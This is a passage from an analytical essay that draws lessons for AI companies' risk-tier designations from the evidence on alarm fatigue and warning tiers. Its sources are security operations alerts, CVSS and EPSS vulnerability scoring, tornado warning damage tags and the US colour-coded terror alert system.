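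Usually a particular nurse is responsible for each patient, which lets researchers time the response. The Swedish departments had no designated staff for their central monitors, and almost everyone Johansson and colleagues interviewed said that the whole team shared responsibility for alarms. One physician said that each team member might assume an alarm was somebody else's problem. An announcement that a model has reached a higher tier is a more extreme case, because no reader outside the company has to respond.

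OpenAI's own safety teams, who have 30 minutes to disprove a monitoring alert, are in a position more like the nurses'. If OpenAI recorded the time of each alert, the response and the final verdict, it could test whether its staff respond more slowly after a run of false alerts, much as Bonafide and colleagues did with nurses.

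## Security alerts and vulnerability severity scores

Security analysts, like nurses, receive far more automated alerts than they can act on. They also use severity ratings for published software flaws. These ratings resemble AI risk tiers more closely than ward monitor alarms do, and about half of the rated flaws are High or Critical.

### From alert to analyst

A security operations centre is a team, in-house or contracted, that watches an organisation's computers for attacks and responds to them. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes how a warning reaches the team. Security tools, such as antivirus programs and systems that scan network traffic for known signs of attack, produce alerts. A central system collects these along with activity logs and context such as which machines have known flaws. Staff write rules that link related events, and when events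 match a rule, the system raises an alarm and gives it a priority. An analyst then decides whether to dismiss the alarm or escalate it.

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners, of whom 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false positives and 12 that the number of alerts was overwhelming. They then interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres. The 99% false-positive rate in their title comes from one lead analyst, who said the team still had to look at every alarm. A survey respondent reported that 50 of every 200 alerts were legitimate, a false-positive rate of 75%.

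Most of the 99% were "benign triggers", which are correct alarms about something the organisation has a good reason to allow. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java works as designed, but many companies run outdated Java. Hospital heart-rate alarms were similar, in that they were usually valid but seldom needed action. Other rules are crude. One customer sold drop-leaf tables, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command. The team couldn't switch the rule off because real attacks use the same words.

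Contractors have a further reason to pass on doubtful alarms, since one engineer said that most analysts are afraid not to raise them with the customer. As with a precautionary designation, a low threshold protects whoever issues the warning from blame for a miss, but here the customer has to check the alarms. The interviews show how analysts see their work, but they can't establish how common each problem is because Alahmadi and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and mostly in the UK.

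In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The centre's nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts, and failed attacks at least 27%. About 0.01% were linked to the 11 attacks that succeeded in that period.

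That 0.01% is still more than 10,000 alerts, because one attack can set off many. In November 2021 an attacker broke into a server through a badly configured database and used it to scan other computers, which produced about 1,100 alerts. An attack that sets off so many alerts is easier to spot than the percentage suggests. Attacks that set off few are harder to spot, and four of the 11 attacks could not be detected from network alerts at all. The team therefore had a very high false alarm ratio and a serious number of misses. Its network is unusually open to outside researchers, so a bank or a government department might have a different mix.

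The base-rate trap also applies to security alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, credits this point to earlier work by Axelsson. If 1 event in 10,000 is part of an attack, and a detector catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, about 99% of its flags are wrong.

None of these counts shows that analysts respond more slowly after many false alarms, as the filmed nurses did. The 2026 survey partly defines alert fatigue by the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, but a short-staffed team would have a high share even if everyone in it were alert. In the most direct test of judgement, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed only 12 employees of one centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees'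 verdicts were correct 83% of the time, though they could rarely give a correct justification. These analysts could still usually tell real alarms from false ones, but people taking part in a study are probably more careful than people at the end of a long shift.

### Target in 2013

In November 2013 attackers entered the network of the US retailer Target, reportedly with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff report, *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), reconstructed the attack from press reports and outside analyses. On 30 November the attackers installed software to move stolen card data out of the network, and a detection system made by FireEye raised an urgent alert. It raised more when they updated the software on 2 and 3 December.

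According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's security centre in Bangalore picked up an alarm and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Data began leaving the network on 2 December. Target learned of the theft ten days later from the US Department of Justice. The thieves took details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million people.

The alert had the generic name "malware.binary". The committee's staff thought Target's employees might have taken it for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming", but did not establish that the alarms were frequent. The case therefore shows people ignoring a correct, high-priority alert, but alarm fatigue is only a plausible explanation.

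False alarms may also have led Target's security staff to turn off a FireEye function that could have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most centres avoid automated responses because their tools raise so many false alarms that an automatic action could disrupt the business. A high false alarm ratio can thus remove a backstop that would work even when people are tired. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts keeps a backstop of this kind, but it will be burdensome to follow if most of the alerts are false.

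### Severity labels

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. The score combines how easy the flaw is to attack, such as whether an attacker needs a login, with how much damage a successful attack would do. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or above are Critical. The widely published version, the base score, does not rise when attackers start using the flaw.

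*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) studied 192,035 flaws published up to the end of 2022. A rule of fixing everything rated High or Critical would have covered 58.1% of them, or about 110,000. Over six and a half years, network sensors had recorded attacks on 6.4% of the full set. The paper also cites research in which companies fixed about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month. A company told to fix everything High or Critical first will usually have to choose among those flaws by some other means.

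The upper labels appear to have been crowded for years because many flaws really are severe, not because of designation inflation. VulnCheck, a security company, found that the number of Critical flaws stayed roughly constant over four years while the total grew, so their share fell. Poleg's *Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated* tracks the flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database has rated itself. The High or Critical share of these stayed near half, with no trend, up to August 2026.

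Poleg's data show a different kind of decline, in the share of flaws that get an independent score. The database rated over 90% of new flaws in early 2024 but only about an eighth by mid-2026, because the number of new flaws tripled while its staff kept rating about as many each month. Most flaws still carry a score from whoever reported them, but users less often have an independent one to compare it with. People reading an AI company's own designation usually have no independent rating either.

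A label that splits flaws 58 to 42 has an entropy of 0.98 bits, almost the maximum for a two-way label. But the split mostly reflects something other than whether attackers will use the flaws. In December 2022, almost 8,000 of the flaws that Jacobs and colleagues studied (about 4%) came under attack. The share was about 6% among flaws rated High or Critical and a little under 2% among the rest. The label therefore gives some information about attacks, but not enough for a company with limited time to decide where to start.

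### A probability for each flaw

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams that also developed CVSS, has published the scores since 2021 and updates them daily. The first version used 16 facts about each flaw and could run in a spreadsheet. The third, which Jacobs and colleagues describe, used 1,477, including the flaw's age, the software's maker and whether attack code was public. A machine learning model trained on past attacks set the weight of each fact.

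Jacobs and colleagues, who maintain the score, tested it on attacks that happened after its training data ended. They scored every flaw as of 1 December 2022 and then counted which ones attackers tried to use over the following month. They compared rules for choosing what to fix on three measures:

- Effort is the share of all published flaws that the rule says to fix.
- Coverage is the share of attacked flaws that the rule includes.
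- Efficiency is the share of the flaws to be fixed that attackers did try to use. It is another name for positive predictive value.

| Rule for what to fix | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more (High and Critical) | 58.1% | 82.1% | About 6% |
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | About 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS probability of 8.8% or more | 7.3% | 82% | About 46% |
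| EPSS probability of 36% or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| On the US list of exploited flaws | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

The approximate efficiency figures follow from the other two columns and the number of flaws attacked that month. A company using the probability score could have covered as many attacked flaws as one using the High and Critical labels, with about an eighth of the work. Restricting the work to flaws with a CVSS score of 9.1 or more barely changed the efficiency, so the top of the severity scale was almost no better at predicting attacks than High and Critical together.

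Later versions gave similar results. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reported that the High and Critical rule required fixing 50.7% of flaws to cover 74.6% of the exploited ones, while EPSS gave the same coverage by fixing 6%. The company now develops the score and sells support for it. Its *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a fifth version for June 2026. The new version scored 0.633, against 0.514 for the fourth, on the company's measure of how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.025.

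### What the comparison leaves out

CVSS was not designed to predict attacks. CERT/CC (2022), a post from a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, notes that the people who run CVSS advise against ranking flaws by base score alone. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence against a common misuse of the labels, but it is a fair test of that misuse because the base score is the one companies usually have.

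The CERT/CC post, whose author belonged to the EPSS working group but had also helped design a rival method, raised a more serious objection. The second version of EPSS counted a flaw as "exploited" only if a commercial intrusion detection system had recognised an attack on a network taking part in the data collection. Only about 10% of published flaws had a detection rule, so the sensors could not have recorded attacks on the rest. The post reported low scores for flaws that attackers were known to be using against internet-connected devices, and advised against relying on EPSS to protect factories or hospitals.

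This also affects the maintainers' test. If the sensors miss a kind of attack, the model doesn't learn to predict it, and the test doesn't count the omission as an error. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards attacks over a network, and the fourth version added data from malware and from software that monitors individual computers. The objection is therefore weaker than in 2022, but outsiders can't easily tell by how much. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), an independent comparison of scoring systems, notes that FIRST does not share the underlying data, model or code.

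EPSS also leaves out the damage an attack would do. A flaw with a 2% chance of attack in a hospital's main records system may deserve attention before one with a 30% chance on a spare test machine. According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), defenders often combine CVSS for severity with EPSS for likelihood. The rival method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, replaces the score with questions about current attacks, severity and exposure that lead to a decision. A software maker and a company using the software answer different questions, since one has to write a fix and the other has to install it. An AI company's risk tiers also lead to required actions, but they don't produce a separate decision for a hospital or a bank.

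### The US catalogue of exploited flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a list of flaws that attackers have already used, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, and federal agencies must give those flaws priority. The list is short, with 1,238 entries at the end of 2024, 185 of them added that year, according to Help Net Security's *Download* (2025), which reports figures from the security company Edgescan. In the same year, companies published 40,009 new flaws, and 768 flaws were publicly reported as exploited for the first time.

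A label this scarce keeps its meaning and is easy to act on. In the maintainers' test, attackers tried to use about half of the catalogue's flaws within the month, but the catalogue covered only 5.9% of all the flaws they tried. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the catalogue, because the agency compiles it for federal agencies, whose attackers may not be the ones the EPSS sensors detect. CERT/CC warns against treating a mismatch between the catalogue and EPSS as an error in either. A listed flaw also counts against the catalogue's efficiency if the sensors recorded no attacks on it that month, even if attackers had used it earlier.

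The catalogue's main weakness is that it lists a flaw only after somebody has been attacked. Waiting for an attack is acceptable for most software flaws, since thousands of companies can learn from one company's loss, but it would be a poor rule for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS* quotes FIRST's own advice that evidence of attackers already using a flaw should override its EPSS score. The catalogue of such flaws also affects other work. In April 2026 ITPro reported that the National Vulnerability Database would analyse flaws in the catalogue within one business day of receiving them, and would otherwise give priority to software that the federal government uses or classes as critical. The agency that runs the database conceded that these criteria might miss some high-impact flaws.

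### Why the score needs outcomes

A flaw with a score of 10% may go unattacked whether or not the score is accurate, so one outcome can't test it. Jacobs and colleagues grouped flaws with similar scores and compared the predicted probability with the share that attackers tried to exploit in the next 30 days. The two matched closely.

They also calculated a Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if an attack happened and 0 if it did not. They call their result of 0.0162 very low, since a perfect score is zero. But attacks are rare, so even a forecaster who gave every flaw a probability of 4% would have scored about 0.039. The model's predictions are clearly better than that, though by less than a reader would think from 0.0162 alone.

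Checking whether predicted chances of attack are accurate takes many cases. If 100 flaws each have a true 1% chance of attack, there is a 37% chance that attackers try none of them, and the result would look the same as if the true chance were close to zero. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) can be checked because it covers hundreds of thousands of flaws, and its third version drew on 6.4 million records of attacks on particular flaws on particular days. A similar continuous score for AI models could be checked against only a few dozen frontier models and almost no recorded catastrophes.

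The EPSS sensors also record attempted attacks on targets that don't have the flaw, so a company can fix the flaw without erasing the evidence that the warning was right. Safeguards on an AI model, by contrast, may erase the evidence that a warning about the model was right.

The model also needs new outcome data. The third version became slightly less accurate over the two years before the fourth replaced it. New data can also change what a score means. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a post comparing the two versions, shows that the share of flaws above a given probability shifted in the fourth, probably because Empirical Security had added thousands of flaws used in malware. A company with a rule to fix every flaw above 10% could have had a different amount of work the next day, even though nobody had decided to move a threshold.

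## Tornado warnings and the move to damage tiers

The US National Weather Service checks its tornado warnings against what happened, so it has the outcome data needed for a risk score. In 2012 it responded to too many false alarms in two ways. Its forecasters apparently began to warn less readily, and it started testing damage tiers on top of the ordinary warning.

### Issuing and checking a warning

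Forecasters issue a tornado warning when radar or reliable reports show a tornado or a developing one. They also weigh the surrounding weather, what they know of how storms evolve, and sometimes instinct (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*). The warning covers a specific area and period and advises most people there to take shelter at once, but it doesn't include the probability of a tornado.

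If no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect, the Weather Service counts a false alarm. The national false alarm ratio was 76% between October 2007 and April 2011 (Obermeier and Anderson, 2014, *Verification and Analysis of Impact-Based Tornado Warnings in the Central Region*). Wolff, Goodnight and colleagues (2025) cite a more recent official figure of 69%, so the share of correct warnings has risen from about one in four to nearly one in three.

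A warning counts as correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area, so most residents of a correctly warned area never encounter one. The Weather Service has no routine way of telling the public that a warning was false, or why.

### What fewer false alarms cost

If Brooks and Correia are right that the threshold for warning rose in 2012, part of the improvement came from that change. The figures fit their estimate that detection would fall about twice as far as the false alarm ratio. Detection was 15 percentage points lower in 2013–2016 than in 2008–2011, while the latest false alarm ratio is about 7 points below its level before 2012. The comparison is rough because the latest ratio comes from later years than the detection figures. Brooks and Correia's summary also contradicts their results by saying that the ratio changed more than detection did.

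Average notice for tornadoes warned of in advance also fell, from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes in 2012–2016. In the later period, forecasters issued the first warning for 12.4% of tornadoes only after touchdown, almost 40% more than the earlier trend implied.

The default length of a warning also fell from 45 minutes to 30 in 2012, which contributed to these losses because a 30-minute warning can't give 40 minutes' notice. But shorter warnings can't explain the drop in false alarms, because a warning that expires sooner is less likely to contain a tornado. The drop therefore supports the idea that the threshold moved.

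Most of the lost detections were of weak tornadoes. Surveyors rate tornadoes by damage, from EF0 to EF5 on the Enhanced Fujita scale, and detection fell most at EF0 and EF1. Notice fell by about the same amount at every strength. Brooks and Correia cite research suggesting that extra notice reduces deaths up to about 15 minutes and does little beyond that. Average notice is still just above 15 minutes, but for some tornadoes people had only five.

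The Weather Service's official targets don't reflect this difference in the harm a miss does. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024), in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*, point out that the targets for detection, false alarms and advance notice are the same whatever a tornado's intensity, so missing a tornado that breaks some branches counts against an office as much as missing one that flattens a town.

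### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

*False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) reports that warnings for hazards with a high false alarm ratio have been shown to become less effective at prompting people to act over time. Research on tornadoes is more divided.

The largest reported effect is on deaths and injuries. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared areas with different false alarm ratios, using a regression on US tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries. They also found that false alarms and advance notice affected casualties about equally, so the Weather Service couldn't save lives by trading one for the other. By that estimate, the 2012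 change would have had roughly no net effect on casualties.

Casualties are only indirect evidence about behaviour, since any regional difference that the regression missed would look like an effect of false alarms. Ripberger and colleagues, whose work Trainor and colleagues describe, found that false alarms and missed tornadoes were both associated with lower trust in the Weather Service, and that lower trust was associated with weaker intentions to respond to future warnings. A forecaster who warns less often to protect the public's trust may therefore lose some of it by missing more tornadoes.

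Trainor and colleagues telephoned households within a month of each of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked people what they had actually done. They completed 804 interviews. Most people thought false alarms were rare. On a scale where 1 meant "never" and 10 "all the time", nearly 65% chose 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. Once the researchers adjusted for other factors, a county's actual ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were.

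The actual ratio did predict behaviour. Their coefficients imply that a county ratio ten points higher went with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. They urged significant caution about this result, with good reason. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part. The 804 respondents also lived in just 17 counties, so there were at most 17 different ratios to compare, and any other difference between those counties could have produced the pattern.

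Differences between the storms are the most likely confounder. Some of the 17 events were violent tornadoes and two were false alarms, but the models did not adjust for storm strength. Each county's ratio also included the year of the event, so a county that had just had a tornado would tend to have a lower ratio, and its residents would have had more reason to shelter.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to respond to tornado warnings, based on four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents estimated their local false alarm ratio at 39% on average, but the actual county average was about 87%, and the two ratios were almost uncorrelated. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people said they had taken action.

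The perceived false alarm ratio did predict action, but contrary to the cry-wolf effect, each extra ten points went with about 8% higher odds of acting. Lim and colleagues call this counterintuitive, and it contradicts another survey, by Jauernic and van den Broeke, in which people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to shelter. One possible explanation is that people who take shelter are more likely to notice when no tornado comes.

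The null result for the actual false alarm ratio isn't strong evidence that false alarms are harmless. Respondents' counties had received an average of about 13 warnings in five years, and with so few, chance would shift a county's measured ratio by nine or ten points. Because the whole spread between respondents was only about 15 points, that much noise would hide a moderate effect.

People may also define false alarms differently from the Weather Service. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described an event that didn't happen as predicted, but 35% described a warning given without good reason. Someone with the second definition wouldn't count a warning for a threatening storm that produced no tornado. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, people felt relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and 58% said they would be more likely to follow later warnings, though 38%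 said they would second-guess them.

The casualty data are the main reason to think that false alarms more likely than not affect people's behaviour, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The effect also doesn't seem to depend on people's conscious estimates of how often warnings are wrong, since those estimates bear so little relation to the actual rate.

### Joplin and the damage tags

On 22 May 2011 an EF5 tornado hit Joplin, Missouri, killing 158 people by Obermeier and Anderson's count and injuring more than 1,000. No tornado had killed more than 100 people since 1953. A warning had been in effect for 19 minutes when the tornado reached the city. The tornado formed and moved so quickly that forecasters did not know about it at first, and they did not issue an update with their strongest wording.

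The Weather Service's assessment concluded that most residents had not taken shelter because they did not fully grasp the danger when they received the warning. In Joplin, the sirens prompted people to turn on their televisions. The assessment recommended tiered warnings that describe the likely damage. It also called for reducing the perception of false alarms, which may be why forecasters raised their threshold the following year.

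Five National Weather Service forecast offices began testing "impact-based" warnings in 2012. The test expanded to the agency's whole Central Region in 2013, and a nationwide rollout came after 2014. The table combines the current definitions, from the Weather Service's *Impact-Based Warnings*, with the 2013 wording.

| Tag | When forecasters use it | Wording in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Base (no tag) | Radar or reliable reports show a tornado or a developing one | Mobile homes "will be damaged or destroyed" |
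| Considerable | Rarely, for a strong tornado already under way | "You are in a life threatening situation" |
| Catastrophic, also called a tornado emergency | Very rarely, for a violent tornado already under way | "You could be killed if not underground or in a tornado shelter" |

Each warning also has a separate label for its source, "radar indicated" or "observed", so readers can tell a suspected tornado from a confirmed one. OpenAI's "High" designation doesn't make this distinction.

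Harrison, McCoy and colleagues held focus groups and interviews with people who issue or pass on the warnings for *Evaluation of the National Weather Service Impact-based Warning Tool* (2014). Of 16 broadcast meteorologists, 15 said the new format added helpful information, compared with 9 of 28 forecasters. Thirteen forecasters doubted that they or others could use the tags correctly, and eight said that colleagues chose them inconsistently. Seven participants feared that the strong language would lead the public to discount warnings.

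Joplin had exposed a problem with how the public responds to warnings, but Harrison and colleagues collected no data on that response. Research on the wording is still thin. Wolff and colleagues cite Casteel's 2016 study of how people respond to impact-based messages, but they want new surveys now that people have lived with the tags for a decade. Experiments on wording usually measure what people say they would do. Trainor and colleagues asked about recent behaviour instead, because hypothetical examples and stated intentions can bias the results.

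### Whether the tags matched the damage

Obermeier and Anderson checked every impact-based warning and update that the Central Region issued from April to November 2013, except those from one office that did not take part. Of the 1,598 statements, 84 had the considerable tag and 3 had the catastrophic tag. They counted a tag as correct if a tornado rated EF3 or higher occurred, because the damage described in the tagged warnings corresponds to at least that rating.

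Only 23 of the 87 tagged statements were correct, a false alarm ratio of 74%. Tagged statements covered 39% of the cases in which such a tornado occurred. A tornado of some strength occurred during 60 of the 87, so forecasters were much better at recognising a tornado than at predicting its strength.

The tag was still informative, even though these numbers look as bad as those for ordinary warnings. Of the statements with a tag, 26% coincided with an EF3 or stronger tornado, compared with about 2.4% of those without one, roughly an elevenfold difference. Tornadoes that strong are so rare that even a useful tag will often be wrong.

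Tag use also varied widely by office. Two of the 37 offices issued 50 of the 87 tags, and 26 issued none. Three offices that used no tags had tornadoes with EF3 or EF4 damage. Part of this variation could be luck, since two outbreaks accounted for most of the tags, but it fits the forecasters' complaints about inconsistency.

All three catastrophic tags were false alarms for a violent tornado. Forecasters issued one on 19 May as a rotating storm approached Wichita, Kansas, but the storm lost its rotation within a single radar scan. In November an EF4 tornado hit New Minden, Illinois, under a warning with no tag. Tags were correct 25% of the time when somebody had seen the tornado and 29% of the time when they were based on radar alone, so confirming that a tornado existed did not help forecasters estimate its strength.

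Some apparent errors may come from the damage scale. A powerful tornado that crosses open country hits few buildings and can receive a low rating, which makes a correct tag look false. Counting each update separately also gives long-lasting storms more weight. When Obermeier and Anderson counted each warning once, by its highest tag, the false alarm ratio fell to about 68% and the detection rate rose to about 45%.

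### Whether forecasters overuse the top tag

Wolff and colleagues examined all 89 tornado emergencies issued in the new format from 2014 to 2023. The table compares them with the tagged statements of 2013, most of which were at the lower "considerable" level.

| What counts as a correct tag | False alarms, tagged statements in 2013 | False alarms, tornado emergencies in 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Any tornado | 31% | 3% |
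| EF3 or stronger | 74% | 30% |
| EF4 or stronger | Not calculated | 69% |

The 3% is low partly because forecasters are supposed to confirm a tornado before declaring an emergency. In 91% of cases, radar already showed debris in the air. As with the US catalogue of exploited software flaws, forecasters mostly apply the top tag after the event has begun, but people further along the tornado's path still have time to shelter.

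The other two figures look better or worse depending on what "catastrophic" means. Obermeier and Anderson took it to mean EF4 or stronger, and by that standard the top tag is wrong as often as an ordinary warning. Wolff and colleagues think the word could reasonably include EF3 too. They still call the 69% a remarkable achievement, since forecasters have to predict a tornado's strength as well as its existence.

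The top tag still appears on less than 1% of tornado warnings, but its use is growing, mostly in the Weather Service's Southern Region. The number of EF3 and stronger tornadoes there explains only 24% of the yearly variation in emergencies. Forecasters may be declaring emergencies for weaker storms than before, which would be designation inflation. But emergencies covered only 23% of all EF3 and stronger tornadoes over the decade, so forecasters may instead be tagging more of the storms they used to leave untagged. Yearly false alarm ratios would help settle the question, but Wolff and colleagues give only the total for the decade.

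Forecasters mostly depart from the official guidance, which suggests declaring a tornado emergency when radar shows winds rotating at 70 knots or more and an index of the surrounding weather reaches 6. Of the 75 emergencies with data on both conditions, two met both. The Weather Service introduced these criteria only in December 2022, so this is weaker evidence of indiscipline than it seems. The weather index also works poorly in the Southeast, and emergencies were no more common for strong tornadoes with a high index than for those with a low one. Forecasters seem to have relied on radar and ignored an index that wasn't helping them.

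Tornado emergencies covered 60% of the tornadoes that killed ten or more people. About two-thirds of emergencies were for tornadoes that killed nobody, but these weren't necessarily mistakes, because the warnings may have persuaded people to shelter. Wolff and colleagues could not separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the tornado's strength.

The tags let forecasters single out the worst storms without raising the threshold for the basic warning, so they avoid the increase in missed tornadoes that came with the 2012 change. They did little to reduce false alarms in the basic tier, which still make up more than two-thirds of warnings. Every tornado warning sets off mobile phone alerts, whatever its tag, so the tags don't reduce how often phones sound. Wolff and colleagues also caution that people used to hearing about emergencies may take an untagged warning less seriously,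 which would have been dangerous in New Minden.

### A probability instead of a yes or no

Forecasters could also give the chance of a tornado. Lim and colleagues cite Roulston and Smith's argument that a yes-or-no forecast contains a hidden assumption about how many false alarms people will tolerate, whereas a probability lets people choose their own threshold for acting.

People should have different thresholds for taking shelter. If sheltering costs C and prevents a loss of L when a tornado comes, it is worthwhile when the probability of a tornado exceeds C/L. A family that can walk down to its basement might have a C/L of 1%, while a factory that has to shut down a production line might have one of 20%. One national threshold can't suit both, but if warnings gave a probability, each could act at its own threshold.

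If 89 emergencies were less than 1% of warnings, the Weather Service issued more than 8,900 warnings in the decade. That would be enough to test whether tornadoes followed about 30% of the warnings that gave a 30% chance. Producing those probabilities would be harder. Forecasters have minutes to decide, and Wolff and colleagues suspect that some have no time to consult data beyond the radar. Giving a probability would also require finer judgements from forecasters, who in 2013 often disagreed about which of three tags to use.

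## Public and official attention to repeated warnings

From 2002 to 2011 the United States had a colour-coded public scale for the risk of terrorism. A tornado warning usually expires within the hour, but this warning had no expiry. Like an AI risk tier, it put an ordered label on a danger that outsiders couldn't check for themselves. A government review in 2009 found the public indifferent to it at best.

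### Five colours, three of them used

Tom Ridge, then the White House homeland security director, announced the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002. Each of its threat levels was supposed to reflect both how likely an attack was and how bad it would be. The government never published criteria for telling one level from the next.

| Colour | Meaning | Use from 2002 to 2011 |
|---|---|---|
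| Green | Low | Never |
| Blue | Guarded | Never |
| Yellow | Elevated | The usual national level |
| Orange | High | Five times nationwide, three times for particular sectors |
| Red | Severe | Once, in August 2006, for flights from the UK |

The five national orange alerts lasted about 98 days in total, so the country was at yellow for about 97% of the time the system operated. The national colour therefore had an entropy of about 0.19 bits on a given day, and it never changed from January 2004 onward. New York City was at orange from the beginning. When the rest of the country went to orange in December 2003, the city's police commissioner called the local level "Orange Plus".

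The city of Columbus, Georgia, made protesters pass through metal detectors and later defended the searches partly by citing the yellow alert. In 2004, a federal appeals court said it could not treat the alert as an exceptional condition after more than two and a half years at yellow.

The system's designers wanted the colours to trigger specific actions. *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007) describes the original plan. Agencies and local officials had twelve months to propose what they would do at each level, and the White House would then adjust the levels to get the responses it wanted. The agencies had more pressing work and never wrote the protocols, so few specific actions were tied to the colours.

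The published alerts gave the public general advice, asking people to be vigilant and report anything suspicious. The Department of Homeland Security also advised them to keep an emergency kit and make a family plan, which made as much sense at yellow as at orange. The notice for the orange alert of May 2003 listed possible targets from dams to gas stations and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, the security writer Bruce Schneier compared the colours unfavourably with DEFCON, the US military's alert scale, under which units take specific actions whenever the level changes.

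### Who stopped responding, and why

In polls from 2003 that Shapiro and Cohen cite, 73% of respondents could name the current level and 57% thought the system provided useful information, but only 9% had changed their daily routine because of an alert. This is weak evidence of fatigue, because the system was about a year old and the government had given most people no reason to change their routine.

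Local officials are a better test, because they were expected to act on the alerts. In September 2002 the police in Phoenix, Arizona, responded to the first orange alert by putting officers on twelve-hour shifts, but they did nothing comparable for later ones. Utah raised its own state level for the first orange alert but stayed at yellow for the next ones, because it had no specific information about a threat. Shapiro and Cohen call this evidence anecdotal. Like the slow nurses, the officials may have been making a sensible judgement, since cities paid most of the cost of extra policing and the federal government reimbursed only some cities, and only in part.

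By August 2004, 40% of the public also believed that rises in the alert level were at least partly political. The administration had given them some grounds for this. In February 2003 it lowered the level from orange to yellow so that it could raise it again when the Iraq war began. An official told reporters that this was to avoid going to red, which would have meant closing public facilities. Anthropic faced a similar incentive under its old policy, when declaring a higher threshold could have required a pause.

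The department then tightened its rule for orange in September 2003, requiring credible and detailed evidence of an imminent attack on the United States. It broke that rule after the London bombings in July 2005, when it raised the level for public transport although its secretary said there was no specific, credible information about an attack in the country. A month later it lowered the level because there was no specific threat. Shapiro and Cohen argue that the main failure was a loss of trust, which the department had no way to win back. I find it hard to separate that from fatigue on their evidence, because either would weaken the response to each successive alert.

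Press interest in the colours had also faded by the time the department used red. From 10 to 14 August 2006, just after British police broke up a plot to bomb airliners, the five major New York newspapers ran 24 stories containing both "terror" and "alert", but only six mentioned the colour system. Reporters wrote about the plot and the new rules for carry-on bags.

### The 2009 review and the system that replaced it

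In September 2009, a task force appointed by the Obama administration concluded that "at its best, there is currently indifference" to the colour-coded alert system and at worst a disturbing lack of confidence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe*. It thought the system worked poorly for the public but reasonably well for institutions, a more favourable view of the institutional side than Shapiro and Cohen's. According to Security Debrief, a blog on homeland security, members split evenly on whether to keep the colours, but all agreed that a system with colours would need substantial reform. The task force also recommended narrower alerts by region and sector, and three levels with "guarded" as the new baseline. The new baseline would have renamed the standing yellow level without changing its precautions.

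In April 2011 the department went further and replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which has no standing level. Officials issue an alert only for a particular threat, choose between two levels of urgency, and give the alert an end date. In a Stanford thesis, *The Problem of Warning*, Grossman (2015) found that officials had issued no alerts under the new system since it began. As with an empty top tier, this could mean that no threat qualified or that officials had set the threshold too high. In December 2015 the department began issuing bulletins for threats that didn't justify an alert.

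### What followed three AI designations

Nobody appears to have measured public or press attention to AI designations. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed how much people had heard about AI in general, and other polls have covered its risks. Without an equivalent of the New York newspaper count, a comparison has to rest on individual articles and official letters and can only be suggestive.

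OpenAI's first High designation, for ChatGPT agent's biology capabilities in July 2025, doesn't appear to have led to any government inquiry. California had not yet enacted SB 53. By February 2026 the biology designation was routine enough that OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covered it in a sentence beginning "Like other recent models", before discussing the new one in cybersecurity.

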